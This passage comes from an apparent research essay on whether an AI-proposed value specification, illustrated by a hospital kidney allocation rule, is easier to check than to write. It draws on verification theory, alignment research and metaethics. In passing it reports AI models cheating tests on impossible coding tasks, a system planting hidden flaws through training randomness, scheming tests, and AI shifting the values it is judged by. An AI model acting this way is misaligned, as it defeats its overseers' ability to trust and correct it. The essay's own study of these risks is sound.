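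Goldwasser and colleagues study a conversation between a prover, who has learned a rule, and a verifier, who can draw a limited number of judged cases. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier, and a dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, must almost never get a poor rule accepted. They measure how rich a class of rules is by its VC dimension, *v*, the largest number of cases on which the rules can produce every possible combination of verdicts. For points rules over 20 facts, *v* is at most 20. If some rule in the class fits perfectly, learning takes a number of cases proportional to *v*, while the number needed for verification does not depend on *v*, so the gap grows without limit as *v* increases.

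When no rule fits perfectly, whether checking takes fewer judgements than learning depends on the class of rules. The paper's easy example starts with cutoffs. Suppose the hospital puts patients on an urgent list once they have waited some number of years, and the panel has to approve the number. The proposer points out that 10% of all patients have waited less than four years and the panel wants them on the list, while another 10% have waited more than six years and the panel wants them off it. A cutoff of four years or more misclassifies the whole first group, and a lower cutoff misclassifies the whole second group, so every cutoff has an error rate of at least 10%. These two groups are a certificate, which the panel can check with a small, fixed number of judged patients, enough to confirm the size of each group. If the proposed cutoff errs 11% of the time, the panel knows that its error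 rate is within one percentage point of the best possible.

If the hospital sets a separate cutoff for each of *v* groups of patients, it needs *v* such certificates. Checking them one at a time would take as many samples as learning, which needs at least on the order of *v*. The verifier can instead test whether the errors are spread across the groups as the prover claims, which takes only about √v samples. For 10,000 groups, that is roughly 100 samples against 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. One weakness is that the accepted rule may have up to twice the best possible error rate, plus a small margin. Without the prover's certificates, even estimating the best possible error rate takes nearly *v* samples, so the verifier needs the certificates as well as the proposed rule to get this saving.

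Goldwasser and colleagues build a hard example, a class with no such pattern to exploit, from randomly chosen rules. Each rule gives "no" for exactly half of all possible cases, and the right answer is assumed to be always "yes". The best rule is then the one whose "no" cases come up least often. To know which rule that is, the verifier has to find out how often the various cases occur, which takes as many samples as learning does, up to a logarithmic factor. A page of points has a regular structure that might allow certificates, but free prose that appeals to fairness and dignity may have no such structure.

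*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) later showed that the saving in the easy example is close to the maximum possible. For any class, a verifier who makes no assumption about how well the best rule fits needs at least on the order of √v / e² samples, where *e* is now the allowed distance from the best rule. With *v* at 20, checking therefore takes at least about 22% as many samples as learning, ignoring constants. The paper also gave a method that uses about √v samples, without the factor of two, for a related class of rules that output "yes" inside a set of intervals. Ngo and Kim's much larger saving is consistent with this limit because their certificates give a weaker guarantee, that the result matches what a given algorithm would have produced.

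Even with a prover's help, the number of samples a checker needs can depend on whether it is confirming a claim or refuting it. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a checker needs about √k samples to verify that data are spread evenly over *k* categories, but only a fixed number, however large *k* is, to verify that they are far from even. Similarly, confirming a kidney rule can take more judgements than refuting one.

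### Handing over part of the judging

The panel could also let someone else make most of the judgements and check a few of them. Suppose a company claims that the panel would accept 95% of its rule's verdicts. Working alone, the panel would need on the order of 1/g² = 10,000 judgements to check this figure to within *g* = 1 percentage point. In the simplest method that Couteau and colleagues describe, the panel draws 10,000 fresh pairs, the company reports whether each verdict is acceptable, and the panel judges only about 1/g = 100 of them, again leaving aside constants. To shift the average by a point, the company would have to misreport about 100 of the 10,000 pairs, and random checks would soon hit one of those. The panel still has to collect all 10,000 pairs, and Couteau and colleagues prove that in general no amount of discussion with the company avoids this.

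The method works less well when the company and the panel honestly disagree, which Couteau and colleagues say is particularly common in evaluations of safety, ethics and cultural appropriateness. If their scores differ by κ on average, the usable gap shrinks from *g* to *g* − 2κ. With a gap of 5 points and an average disagreement of 2, only 1 point is left, and the panel must make about 500 judgements instead of about 20. At an average disagreement of 2.5 points, no gap is left and the guarantee no longer holds.

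With two rival helpers, the panel may need to judge only one pair, however many are sampled. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) assumes that at least one helper is honest. Each helper reports how the panel would decide every sampled pair. If the reports differ, the panel judges one disputed pair itself and accepts the remaining reports from whichever helper was right about it. That judgement has to be correct, and a panel that errs 15% of the time would side with the wrong helper 15% of the time. The panel must also be free to choose the pair. If it can judge only randomly drawn pairs, it needs at least on the order of 100 judgements to find the better rule to within one percentage point.

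### Short tests that assume a lot

A checker who assumes more about how verdicts are related can use a much shorter test. Suppose the panel cares only about life gained and time waited, and trades one against the other at a fixed rate. An AI system proposes that a year of life gained should count for as much as 1.75 years of waiting. The panel can check this with two pairs. In both, the first patient would gain ten more months of life than the second. If the second patient has waited 17 months longer, the proposed rate implies that the panel should choose the first. If the second has waited 18 months longer, it implies that the panel should choose the second. If the panel makes both choices, the proposed rate is right to within 0.05, which is precise enough to determine the verdict on nearly all the 550 billion pairs. But the same assumption also reduces the number of judgements needed to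 learn the rate. If the rate lies somewhere between 0 and 10, the panel can find it to the same precision with seven judgements, each of which halves the range.

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, worked out when such short tests exist for robots. Their aim was a kind of driver's test that a person could give any robot to find out whether it behaves as the person's values require. They count a robot as aligned if any behaviour that is best by its own reward function, the formula it uses to score outcomes, is also best by the person's. They prove that a short exact test is possible if the robot always acts to maximise its reward and both reward functions are weighted sums of the same features. In one example, a robot crosses a grid where it earns 50 points for reaching a green square, loses 1 for each white square and loses 50 for each blue square, which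 stands for water. Two questions are enough to certify any such robot. The first is whether it would rather finish than wander over more white squares, and the second is whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

If the tester can also design the robot's environment, two tests cover every environment with the same states and rewards. In each state, the robot may stay put or take a gamble between the states the person rates best and worst. Someone who rates a state at 0.60 might check that the robot prefers staying to a 55% chance of the best state, but prefers a 65% chance to staying. The robot's own rating then lies between 0.55 and 0.65. Learning the robot's values in the same way takes a number of tests that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. However, each test reveals what the robot would do in every state, so two tests may provide thousands of answers.

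Exact checking by watching a robot's actions is impossible unless we assume the robot maximises something. A robot that acts at random could choose correctly every time the tester looks, so no finite number of observations can certify it.

A written points rule meets that first condition better than a robot does, because it applies the same weights every time. The shared features requirement is harder to meet. If the panel also cares about disability but the rule omits it, the two pairs above will still come out as predicted and the rule will pass. Brown and colleagues reply that features can be arbitrarily complex, that robots can sometimes detect when their features fail to explain what a person wants, and that a test built on imperfect features may still be useful.

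Their experiments support only part of this. In a driving simulator, with a computer standing in for the human, the best tests identified aligned robots with 100% accuracy, and one of these used only six questions. In a pilot study the researchers used their own preferences instead, and accuracy peaked at 72% on a set of robots chosen so that about half were aligned. Some of the shortfall may come from how they decided which robots were aligned. They had no written specification of their values to compare the robots with, so they counted a robot as aligned if its driving looked reasonable to them. They call this procedure unjustified because it ignores situations that a sensible driver would rarely get into.

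## Why mathematics and code are cheap to check, and whether value questions differ

Brown and colleagues' tests worked better when a computer with a written reward function stood in for the person than when the researchers relied on their own unwritten preferences. Mathematicians and programmers are usually in the computer's position, because they can say in advance what would count as a correct answer, and a machine can often check whether they have one. The kidney panel is closer to the researchers' position. How much harder this makes the panel's task depends on why mathematics and code are easy to check, and on how many of those reasons also apply to values.

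### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

Leike places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction. Its examples of crisp tasks are proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment, and it classes deciding what a research paper implies as fuzzy.

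The paper, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also separates fuzzy tasks by how well people judge them. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Other fuzzy tasks are hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the answers is systematically wrong. For example, most 19th-century physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. They gave up the idea only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. A panel of leading physicists in 1880 would probably have agreed on the wrong answer.

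Bowkis and colleagues were writing about alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but the distinction matters just as much for values. The panel can judge a kidney rule well without being able to explain its verdict if the task is like spotting a bus, but if it is like judging the aether, the panel may be unanimous and confident but wrong.

Tasks can be hard to check for reasons unrelated to one another. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares sorting tasks into "easy to verify" and "hard to verify" with sorting birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader of that post expects AI to take over tasks that are hard to check only because checking is expensive much sooner than other hard-to-check tasks. Judging 300 pairs of patients is expensive, but a bigger budget may not make it easier to decide whether years of life should count for more than years of waiting.

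### Five reasons why proofs and programs are cheap to check

Checking a proof or a program takes little effort because people agree on what counts as success, and a machine or a consistent judge can apply that standard. It also helps that results expose mistakes, that a checker can examine each step separately, and that several people can check the same work independently. Value questions partly share some of these advantages.

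Mathematicians agree that each line of a proof must follow from earlier lines or from the axioms, so they rarely argue for long about whether a short proof is correct. The members of the kidney panel also agree on some things, and would all reject a rule that favoured patients who share the surgeon's surname. But they may disagree about how much a year of waiting should count, which is what the rule is supposed to settle.

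Checking often becomes easy only after someone has done a lot of work. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that checking an answer to a competition problem is trivial with the answer key, and that good test cases make it quick to check code that would be tedious to read. Preparation helps less if the task is to name a Dutch footballer, because a checker with a list of famous ones still has to look up anyone who is not on it. The kidney panel could write an answer key by agreeing on verdicts for 200 pairs of patients, and a computer could then reject any rule that contradicted them. However, the panel's key would record its opinions, including any prejudices, whereas an answer key in mathematics records facts that anyone can work out again.

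A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step of a proof is valid, gives everyone the same verdict every time. Panel members change their minds, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because they are tired. A model trained to imitate the panel, as in Leike's simulated juries, could answer more consistently, but it would also repeat the panel's mistakes more consistently.

Feedback from results eventually corrected the physicists. According to Bowkis and colleagues, science has mostly progressed despite poor individual judgement because researchers kept testing and revising their ideas. This works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. After five years the hospital will know how many patients died waiting and how long the transplanted kidneys lasted. These figures will show whether the rule overestimated the years that older patients would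 gain, but not whether it was right to count those years so heavily. Complaints and regrets are a kind of feedback about values, but the panel has to decide which complaints are justified.

The hospital can at least repeal a bad rule. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research lacks safe feedback, because an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous AI system before anyone noticed the error. A powerful system acting on a flawed value specification would pose the same problem.

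A reader can check a long proof line by line, and the proof is valid if every line is. The panel can also check a kidney rule clause by clause, but the clauses may interact, as the deductions for distance and missed appointments did. Splitting up a fuzzy task can also leave fuzzy pieces. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of judging how relevant an experiment is to the safety of a new AI system, which is one step in a larger assessment and still a matter of judgement. They think splitting helps as long as each piece is easier to judge than the whole, but it is not obvious that "how many months of waiting are worth a year of life?" is easier to answer than "is this rule fair?"

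Extra reviewers help much more when their mistakes are independent. If five reviewers each have a 30% chance of missing a flaw, and their mistakes are independent, all five miss it only 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time. If they all miss it for the same reason, such as a prejudice they grew up with, the chance is still 30%. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar trap in which ten papers all suggest that a new AI system is safe, but all ten depend on the same theory of how such systems behave, so anyone who treats them as independent evidence will be overconfident. Human reviewers can share biases, and AI systems can share training data and methods. Mathematicians have shared blind spots too, but a proof checker does not have those blind spots.

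### Leike's evidence that evaluation is easier

Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) briefly appeals to P and NP, then supports his claim that evaluation is easier than generation mainly with everyday examples.

Spectators at a football match, for example, can tell who is winning, and often which moves are brilliant, although very few of them could play at that level. Leike argues that nobody would enjoy watching a sport they couldn't judge this way. But football's rules and scoreboard define what winning is, and nothing similar defines a good kidney rule, unless "good" just means whatever the panel accepts.

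Products are a closer comparison. Comparing two smartphones is much easier than building a better one, even for fuzzy qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. But Leike notes that where buyers cannot judge quality and there is little regulation, poor products often flood the market. Nutritional supplements often lack the advertised benefits or the stated dose, and a buyer would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out. A value specification may be more like a supplement than a phone, because its wording is easy to inspect but its effects depend on cases the reader has not seen.

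Leike also points out that companies spend much less effort evaluating employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If these evaluations carried no information, he argues, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped them should outcompete the others. He doesn't claim that the evaluations are accurate. His argument supports the view that low-effort evaluation is better than guessing, but the kidney panel needs more than that.

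He gives several exceptions himself. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a file contains an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Work designed to deceive the checker may also be much harder to judge than honest work. For example, a malicious system could plant a hidden flaw in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know the trick would miss it.

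Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is when the checker can't get feedback from the real world. If a reviewer can't run a program because it might be dangerous, rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a hidden flaw. The kidney panel can run the proposed rule on last year's patients and see who would have received a kidney, but there are no past cases for testing a specification of what an AI system should do in situations that have never arisen.

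He also argues more generally that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every developer would have to solve it alone. Similarly, if nobody could recognise a better moral view presented by someone else, moral arguments would change minds only by luck or pressure. They sometimes seem to change minds for good reasons, which suggests that people have some ability to recognise good values. But people also find bad moral arguments convincing, so a change of mind does not show that the new view is better.

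### What agreement between reviewers shows

Leike's only figures come from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had separate committees review the same papers. He estimates that writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours, while four three-hour reviews take 12. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on accepting those rated highly enough for a talk. By comparison, the people who rated AI answers for OpenAI agreed with one another about 70–80% of the time.

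The 77% agreement is less impressive if committees reject most papers. Suppose each committee accepts a quarter of them. Two committees choosing at random would then agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of papers. With 77% agreement, they disagree on 23%. Each committee accepts half of these, or 11.5% of all papers, which is 46% of its acceptances. The reviewers can tell a good paper from a bad one better than chance, but a different committee would reject nearly half the accepted papers.

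Agreement also does not show that the committees are right. Suppose that every paper either deserves acceptance or doesn't, and that each committee independently decides correctly with probability *p*. They then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 77% whether *p* is about 87% or about 13%. Nobody thinks that reviewers are wrong 87% of the time, but we can't rule that out from the agreement rate alone. If both committees undervalue unfashionable topics, their mistakes are not independent, and they will agree more often without being right more often.

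Leike's claim is narrower than this. He says that evaluation is easier for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS, and leaves aside whether such papers advance knowledge. The reviewers' decision determines success at that task. By the same reasoning, a rule that two kidney panels accept is probably one that panels like, but they may like it because it is fair or because they share a prejudice.

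The reviewers were also judging papers written by people. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, so reviewers may not know where to look for them. In their example, an AI system doing research writes a test for scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The name could reveal to the model that it is being tested, a mistake few human researchers would make.

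Leike has since become more optimistic about alignment as a whole, but less so about fuzzy tasks. In *Alignment is not solved*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, he reports that his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though they were the focus of its scalable oversight research for much of that year. The team's best guess is that the fuzzy tasks with reliable labels, meaning answers that researchers trust, don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help people reason add little. This may be hard to avoid, because reliable labels are easy to collect when people can see the right answer without help, but doubtful on the tasks where they need it.

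He thinks alignment research may not have to wait for a solution. Some progress is measurable, and in other areas researchers could write a rubric, train a model to score well on it, and refine the rubric whenever the model finds a way to cheat. A rubric would help the kidney panel much less, because a rubric for judging kidney rules would have to state how much years of life and years of waiting matter. It would be another value specification that someone would have to check.

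### Checking the definitions and the tests

Engineers distinguish verification, which means checking whether a product meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification is the right one. Elsewhere, this report uses "verification" for deciding whether a proposed rule is good, which engineers would call validation. Even if a programmer proved that the hospital's computer awards points exactly as the page says, the panel would still not know whether the page was good.

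Mathematics needs validation too. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Someone who forgets this and states a theorem about the difference between two patients' waiting times may have a valid proof of something she did not mean. Lean guarantees that the proof follows from the definitions, but she has to notice that one of them is wrong for her purpose.

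Tests for code can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems for AI systems, checks solutions with automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, not counting any faults in the other 362. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark had lost its value as a measure of coding ability.

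Tests can also accept bad work. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Even an honest solution may pass every test and still be clumsy or hard for other programmers to maintain. *Benchmarking real work* therefore suggests asking software maintainers whether they would accept an AI system's proposed change, which is a fuzzy judgement even though people usually call coding a crisp task.

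Mathematics and code also involve fuzzy questions, but they are easy to check because people can answer those questions once and reuse the answers. Mathematicians settled on a definition of a prime number long ago, and thousands of theorems now use it. If a definition is bad, someone usually notices strange consequences eventually. With a kidney allocation rule, almost all the work is deciding whether the definitions are right. Once the panel has settled what fairness requires, checking that the points follow from it takes an afternoon.

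### Questions without a known method

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and philosophy, doubts that anyone knows how to check philosophical claims. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, he compared AI doing philosophy with AI drawing human hands, which image generators often drew with four or six fingers. Dai didn't think hands were a fundamentally hard problem, since anyone can recognise a bad hand, people understand how hands work, and developers can always photograph more of them. Image generators have since become much better at hands.

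Dai argued that philosophy has none of these advantages, because good examples are scarce and slow to produce, nobody has a good explicit understanding of the principles involved, and it is hard to tell how well an AI system is doing philosophy. If he is right, the kidney panel has a more basic problem than a shortage of time. It can argue about whether waiting time matters morally, but it has no established way to check whether its arguments are good.

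A reader replied that philosophers do not agree on who should judge. An analytic philosopher, who prizes explicit argument and logic, may dismiss work in the style of Jacques Derrida as bad philosophy, while a follower of Derrida may say that analytic work is not philosophy at all. The choice of judges would then largely determine the verdict. Dai hopes that people can first work out what both groups are doing when they do philosophy, and then decide how to proceed. If they can't do so in time, he expects developers to choose training material according to their own taste. He also worries that AI systems will seem to improve at philosophy more than they really do. Almost nobody trusted them with it when he wrote, but people might start to, and it could be hard to persuade them to stop.

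Some of the difficulty of checking answers to value questions comes from how people use the word "philosophy". *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing* defines it roughly as the problems left over after people have moved every problem with a known formal method into its own field. Logic and physics were once part of philosophy. On this definition, philosophy will always look hard to check, because a question stops being philosophical once people learn how to check its answers. Some value questions may leave philosophy in the same way. Economists can already prove which methods of dividing a resource meet a stated condition, such as that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Whether that condition is what fairness requires is still a philosophical question.

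The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a similar distinction in a 2025 essay on whether AI systems could safely automate alignment research. He contrasts empirical research, which people can evaluate by experiment, with conceptual research, for which neither experiments nor formal methods help much. Because the distinction depends on how work can be checked, he does not count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual breakthrough. Physicists could check it through its predictions and its mathematics. He thinks people have a decent record of evaluating work in physics, biology and computer science, and a worse one in philosophy and in speculation about the future.

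A critic objected that empirical science also depends on conceptual work. He had found two figures for how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would not have resolved the conflict, since each result was probably repeatable. He thought one group had made a mistaken assumption about what it was measuring. Carlsmith agreed that noticing this takes conceptual thinking, but replied that once someone suggests the explanation, an experiment can plausibly test it. By contrast, no experiment can test a panel member's suggestion that the kidney rule should count chances of survival instead of years of life.

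### Which kind of task value questions are

Leike wrote in 2022 that learning human values should not, in theory, be fundamentally different from learning to recognise a cat in an image, though he thought it less clear that this would work in practice. In support, he pointed to language models that had learned from human judgements to write better summaries and more helpful answers. One of them, InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, needed only about 50,000 human comparisons. These models succeeded by giving answers that people preferred, so the results show that people's preferences are consistent enough to learn from, but not that the preferences are right or that people would judge a general rule as well as they judge a single answer.

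Some value questions resemble the bus. The panel does not need a theory of fairness to reject the rule that favours patients who share the surgeon's surname. Other questions look more like the aether. Most Americans in 1800 would have confidently condemned interracial marriage, and most people today think they were systematically wrong. However, an experiment helped convince physicists that the aether did not exist, whereas the verdict on the Americans of 1800 comes from later people's moral judgement. If Yudkowsky is right that a good future would horrify people today, some of the panel's confident judgements are mistaken too, and it cannot tell which.

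This makes it difficult to measure how well people judge values. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying hard-to-supervise tasks by choosing ones that experts can judge and laypeople can't, then using the experts' answers to measure how often laypeople are wrong. That would work for the medical part of the kidney rule, since kidney specialists can estimate how many years a transplant will add, but nobody has comparable authority on how much those years should count.

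The panel can still detect some of its mistakes without an expert. Suppose it gives the kidney to the older patient when her name comes first on the form, and to the younger patient when his name comes first. If the order of the names is irrelevant, as everyone on the panel would accept, at least one of these verdicts is wrong. This test catches inconsistency, but not a mistake the panel makes every time.

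## What would make a value specification right

Suppose that every member of the kidney panel undervalues disabled patients in every case, however often the hospital asks. This is a mistake only if something besides the panel's verdicts makes a kidney rule right. Philosophers disagree about whether anything does, and the answer affects how hard the rule is to check. A rule might be right because people now endorse it, because they would endorse it after ideal reflection, or for reasons that don't depend on what anyone thinks of it.

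### What people endorse now

If a rule is right whenever the people it serves endorse it, the hospital can check it by asking them. A random sample of about 1,070 people is enough to estimate the share of the public that approves to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. This requires no moral insight, however hard the rule was to write.

The hospital still has to decide what to ask. People may approve the page and then object to how it treats the disabled patient, so one of these opinions has to take priority. A group may also have no settled favourite. Suppose a three-person panel is choosing among a rule based on years gained, one based on waiting time, and a lottery. The first member ranks them in that order. The second ranks waiting time first, then the lottery, then years gained. The third ranks the lottery first, then years gained, then waiting time. Whichever rule the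 panel adopts, two members will prefer the same alternative.

Votes also reveal little about people's reasons for them. Spizzirri points out in *The Specification Trap* (2026) that someone who picks one of two options may be acting on a deep moral commitment, a whim, a wish to fit in or a misunderstanding, and the record of the choice looks the same in each case. He concludes that no amount of such data can settle what people ought to choose. But someone who thinks that endorsement makes a rule right can count the whims along with the commitments.

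A harder objection is that if approval makes a rule right, an approved rule can never be mistaken. On this view, if most Americans in 1800 endorsed a ban on interracial marriage, the ban was right in 1800, and those who later rejected it were not correcting an error. A panel member who asked "we all approve of this rule, but is it fair?" would already have the answer from the vote. Yet people ask such questions, and sometimes change their minds as a result.

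Under this account, a proposer can also succeed by changing what people want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for cases in which an AI system's actions change the values by which people later judge it. If present endorsement is the standard, a system can make its rule right by persuading the panel to care less about disabled patients. Approval may still matter for another reason, since a public hospital arguably shouldn't impose a rule its patients reject, but people can consent to a bad rule.

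### What people would endorse after ideal reflection

Some changes of mind look like clear improvements. In *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, Loeb (1995) describes a thirsty person who stops wanting a drink on learning that it is poisoned, and someone who wants to see a man hanged until he learns that the man is the defence lawyer. Such cases suggest a standard that corrects people's present wishes without appealing to anything beyond them.

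David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1999, first published in 1989), defined a value as something that we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Nolan (2021) explains these terms in *What Would Lewis Do?*. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves cigarettes and wishes she didn't does not value them. The ideal conditions are a kind of imaginative acquaintance, in which a person vividly imagines what the thing would be like. "We" may be a large group or even just the speaker.

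On this view, a kidney rule is right if the panel's members would value it after fully imagining life under it, including the lives of the patients who would die waiting. Lewis's theory explains value in terms of people's attitudes, but he denied that people's beliefs about value are automatically true. So the panel can be unanimous and still be wrong about the disabled patient, just as the thirsty person was wrong about the glass.

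This makes checking harder, because the panel can report what it endorses now but can only predict what it would endorse after ideal reflection. Suppose that on 95% of pairs, its ten-minute verdict matches the one it would reach after ideal reflection. A rule that copies the ten-minute verdicts always passes the 300-pair test, although it is wrong on 5% of pairs. A rule that is exactly right passes only if the panel makes no mistakes on the 300 pairs, which has a probability of 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. If the panel tolerates 5% disagreement instead, a rule that passes may be exactly right or may be wrong on as many as 10% of pairs.

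The panel can do better only by carrying out some of the reflection. To find out whether it would still endorse the page, it has to think through how much a year of waiting should count and whether a shorter life expectancy should ever count against a patient. These same questions stopped it from writing the page. The panel can't be sure its approval would last until it has finished this work, and by then it could write the rule itself. Checking the page may therefore be almost as hard as writing it.

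Having a written specification saves the panel some work, because it can reject the specification on a single objection that it is sure would survive reflection. The members may be that sure of their objection to a rule that favours the surgeon's namesakes, but less sure about the disabled patient, because an argument they have not heard might change their minds.

The proposer can also supply arguments, but the panel's conclusion may depend on the order in which it hears them. If ten considerations bear on the rule, there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, and the proposer chooses one. Even if the panel endorses the rule after hearing the considerations in that order, it might not have done so after hearing them in another.

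People may also be poor at predicting where reflection leads. Hobbhahn and Landgrebe surveyed about 1,000 Americans in 2022 on moral questions and on ways to settle them, such as a debate between well-meaning experts or thinking for a long time. Most respondents expected the results to come out a bit closer to their own present view. But the sample was sharply divided on abortion, and a single result cannot move towards both sides. A panel member who feels sure that reflection would support her may just be restating her present opinion.

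An AI system might predict the result of the panel's reflection better than the panel can, and announce it. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, asks whether people would want such an oracle. If people ask what is valuable only to get the correct answer, an oracle saves them the trouble of working it out. But they may ask because they want to do the thinking and feeling themselves, and then an oracle's answer would be like learning the killer's name on the first page of a thriller. She suggests that people who hold theories like Lewis's should prefer the second explanation. If she is right, the panel could use an AI system's page in its own deliberation, but even a correct page would not replace that deliberation.

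### Whether the ideal adviser has any authority

Philosophers have worked out idealised endorsement in most detail for the simpler question of what is good for a single person. Norlin (1995) summarises one version, in which what is good for someone is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood her situation and the lives open to her, with her imagination as well as her intellect. Her fully informed self serves as an "Ideal Advisor". Peter Railton, who defended a view of this kind in 1986, also required a person's good to have some connection with what he would find attractive, at least if he were rational and aware. Without that connection, Railton wrote, the result would be an "intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" (quoted in Fanciullo, *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*).

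Fanciullo notes that many philosophers agree with this demand but few agree on how to understand it. The interpretation affects how useful a person's reaction is for checking a proposal about her good. If her good must appeal to her as she is now, or after a fair explanation, then a proposal that still doesn't appeal to her is probably wrong. If it must appeal only to a fully informed and rational version of her, her indifference may show only how far she is from that version.

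Railton did not think the demand held for every kind of moral or evaluative judgement. This matters for the hospital because a kidney rule chooses between two patients, and the one who loses may find nothing attractive in the verdict even if it is fair. Getting from one person's good to a fair rule for many people therefore requires a further argument, which the ideal-adviser account does not provide.

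Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, doubts that full information gives anyone a single authoritative viewpoint, even about her own life. She considers people who must choose between a religious and a secular life, or between art and business. Each choice would make the chooser a different person, who would come to value some of the activities of that life. A fully informed adviser would need to know both lives from the inside to compare them. But knowing a religious life from the inside may involve caring about it in a way that the secular person does not, and it is unclear whether the religious or the secular person should do the comparing.

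Even if some adviser could hold all the experiences together, her opinion might carry no weight with the actual person. Murphy (1999) compares Rosati's objection with an older objection to John Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose in an imagined situation of fairness. Critics replied that imaginary people's choices do not bind real people. Murphy also cites David Sobel's argument that the limitations idealisation removes help shape people's capacity to value things. A panel member may care about years spent waiting partly because her own years are limited. An adviser with unlimited time to reflect might see less reason to care.

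*The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu's thesis on Rosati's objection, defends the ideal adviser against part of it. Rosati argued that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, so it cannot properly address what kind of person to become, since her ideals may conflict with those motives. Beaulieu proposes counting a person's ideals among her motives. This would let the adviser draw on more of the actual person, but the problem of comparing lives from the inside would remain.

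### Standards that do not depend on anyone's attitudes

A moral realist, as the term is used here, thinks that some rules are right regardless of what anyone thinks of them or would think after reflection. Lewis considered this impossible. In a passage Svavarsdóttir quotes, he asked for a detailed story about some specific thing that is a value although we are not disposed to value it, and said he had no idea how to fill in the details. Svavarsdóttir replies that theology can supply such a story. She also gives the everyday example of someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean but doubts that this has great value. She concludes that Lewis has not captured the ordinary concept of value, though his definition might still be a useful replacement for it.

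If realists are right, a correct specification can be very easy to write. "Give each kidney to the patient whom the true moral theory favours" fits on one line and is right by definition. This is a form of Bostrom's indirect normativity, and Dale and Saad (2024) call such goals indirect normative targets in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. But the panel can't learn from this specification who would get a kidney, so it would have to check the machine's verdicts instead. With a page of points, the panel can at least see which claims it is accepting.

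People can check such a page against a standard independent of their attitudes only if they have a moral sense that detects whether rules are right. Suppose that a proposed rule has an even chance of being right, and that the panel approves 80% of right rules and 40% of wrong ones. Its approval then raises the chance that the rule is right to 67%. If the panel instead approves 60% of right rules and 60% of wrong ones, its approval leaves the chance at 50%, however carefully the members deliberate.

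Evolutionary debunking arguments are meant to show that people are in the second position. Dale and Saad explain them with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discovers that she was given a pill designed to produce this belief. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but she no longer has any reason to hold it. In the debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. Selection shaped human values, and the philosopher Sharon Street, who developed one of these arguments in 2006, holds that there is no reason to think that knowing moral truths would have helped our ancestors reproduce. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the values that did help were also the true ones.

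Adding panel members does not help if they all inherited the same tendencies. If the broadest version of the argument is right, telling the machine to follow the true moral theory does not help either. Dale and Saad point out that choosing this target relies on a moral judgement, which the argument also undermines.

Other versions challenge only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines the case for egoism but not for universal benevolence. Joshua Greene claims that judgements about duties have less justification than judgements about consequences. In the hospital case, an argument like Greene's might weaken the panel's conviction that a long wait gives a patient a claim, or that the rule must not disadvantage disabled people, without challenging the value of extra years of life. The proposer could then dismiss the panel's strongest counterexample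 as a product of evolution, and the panel would need to judge whether the dismissal was sound, which is a hard philosophical question.

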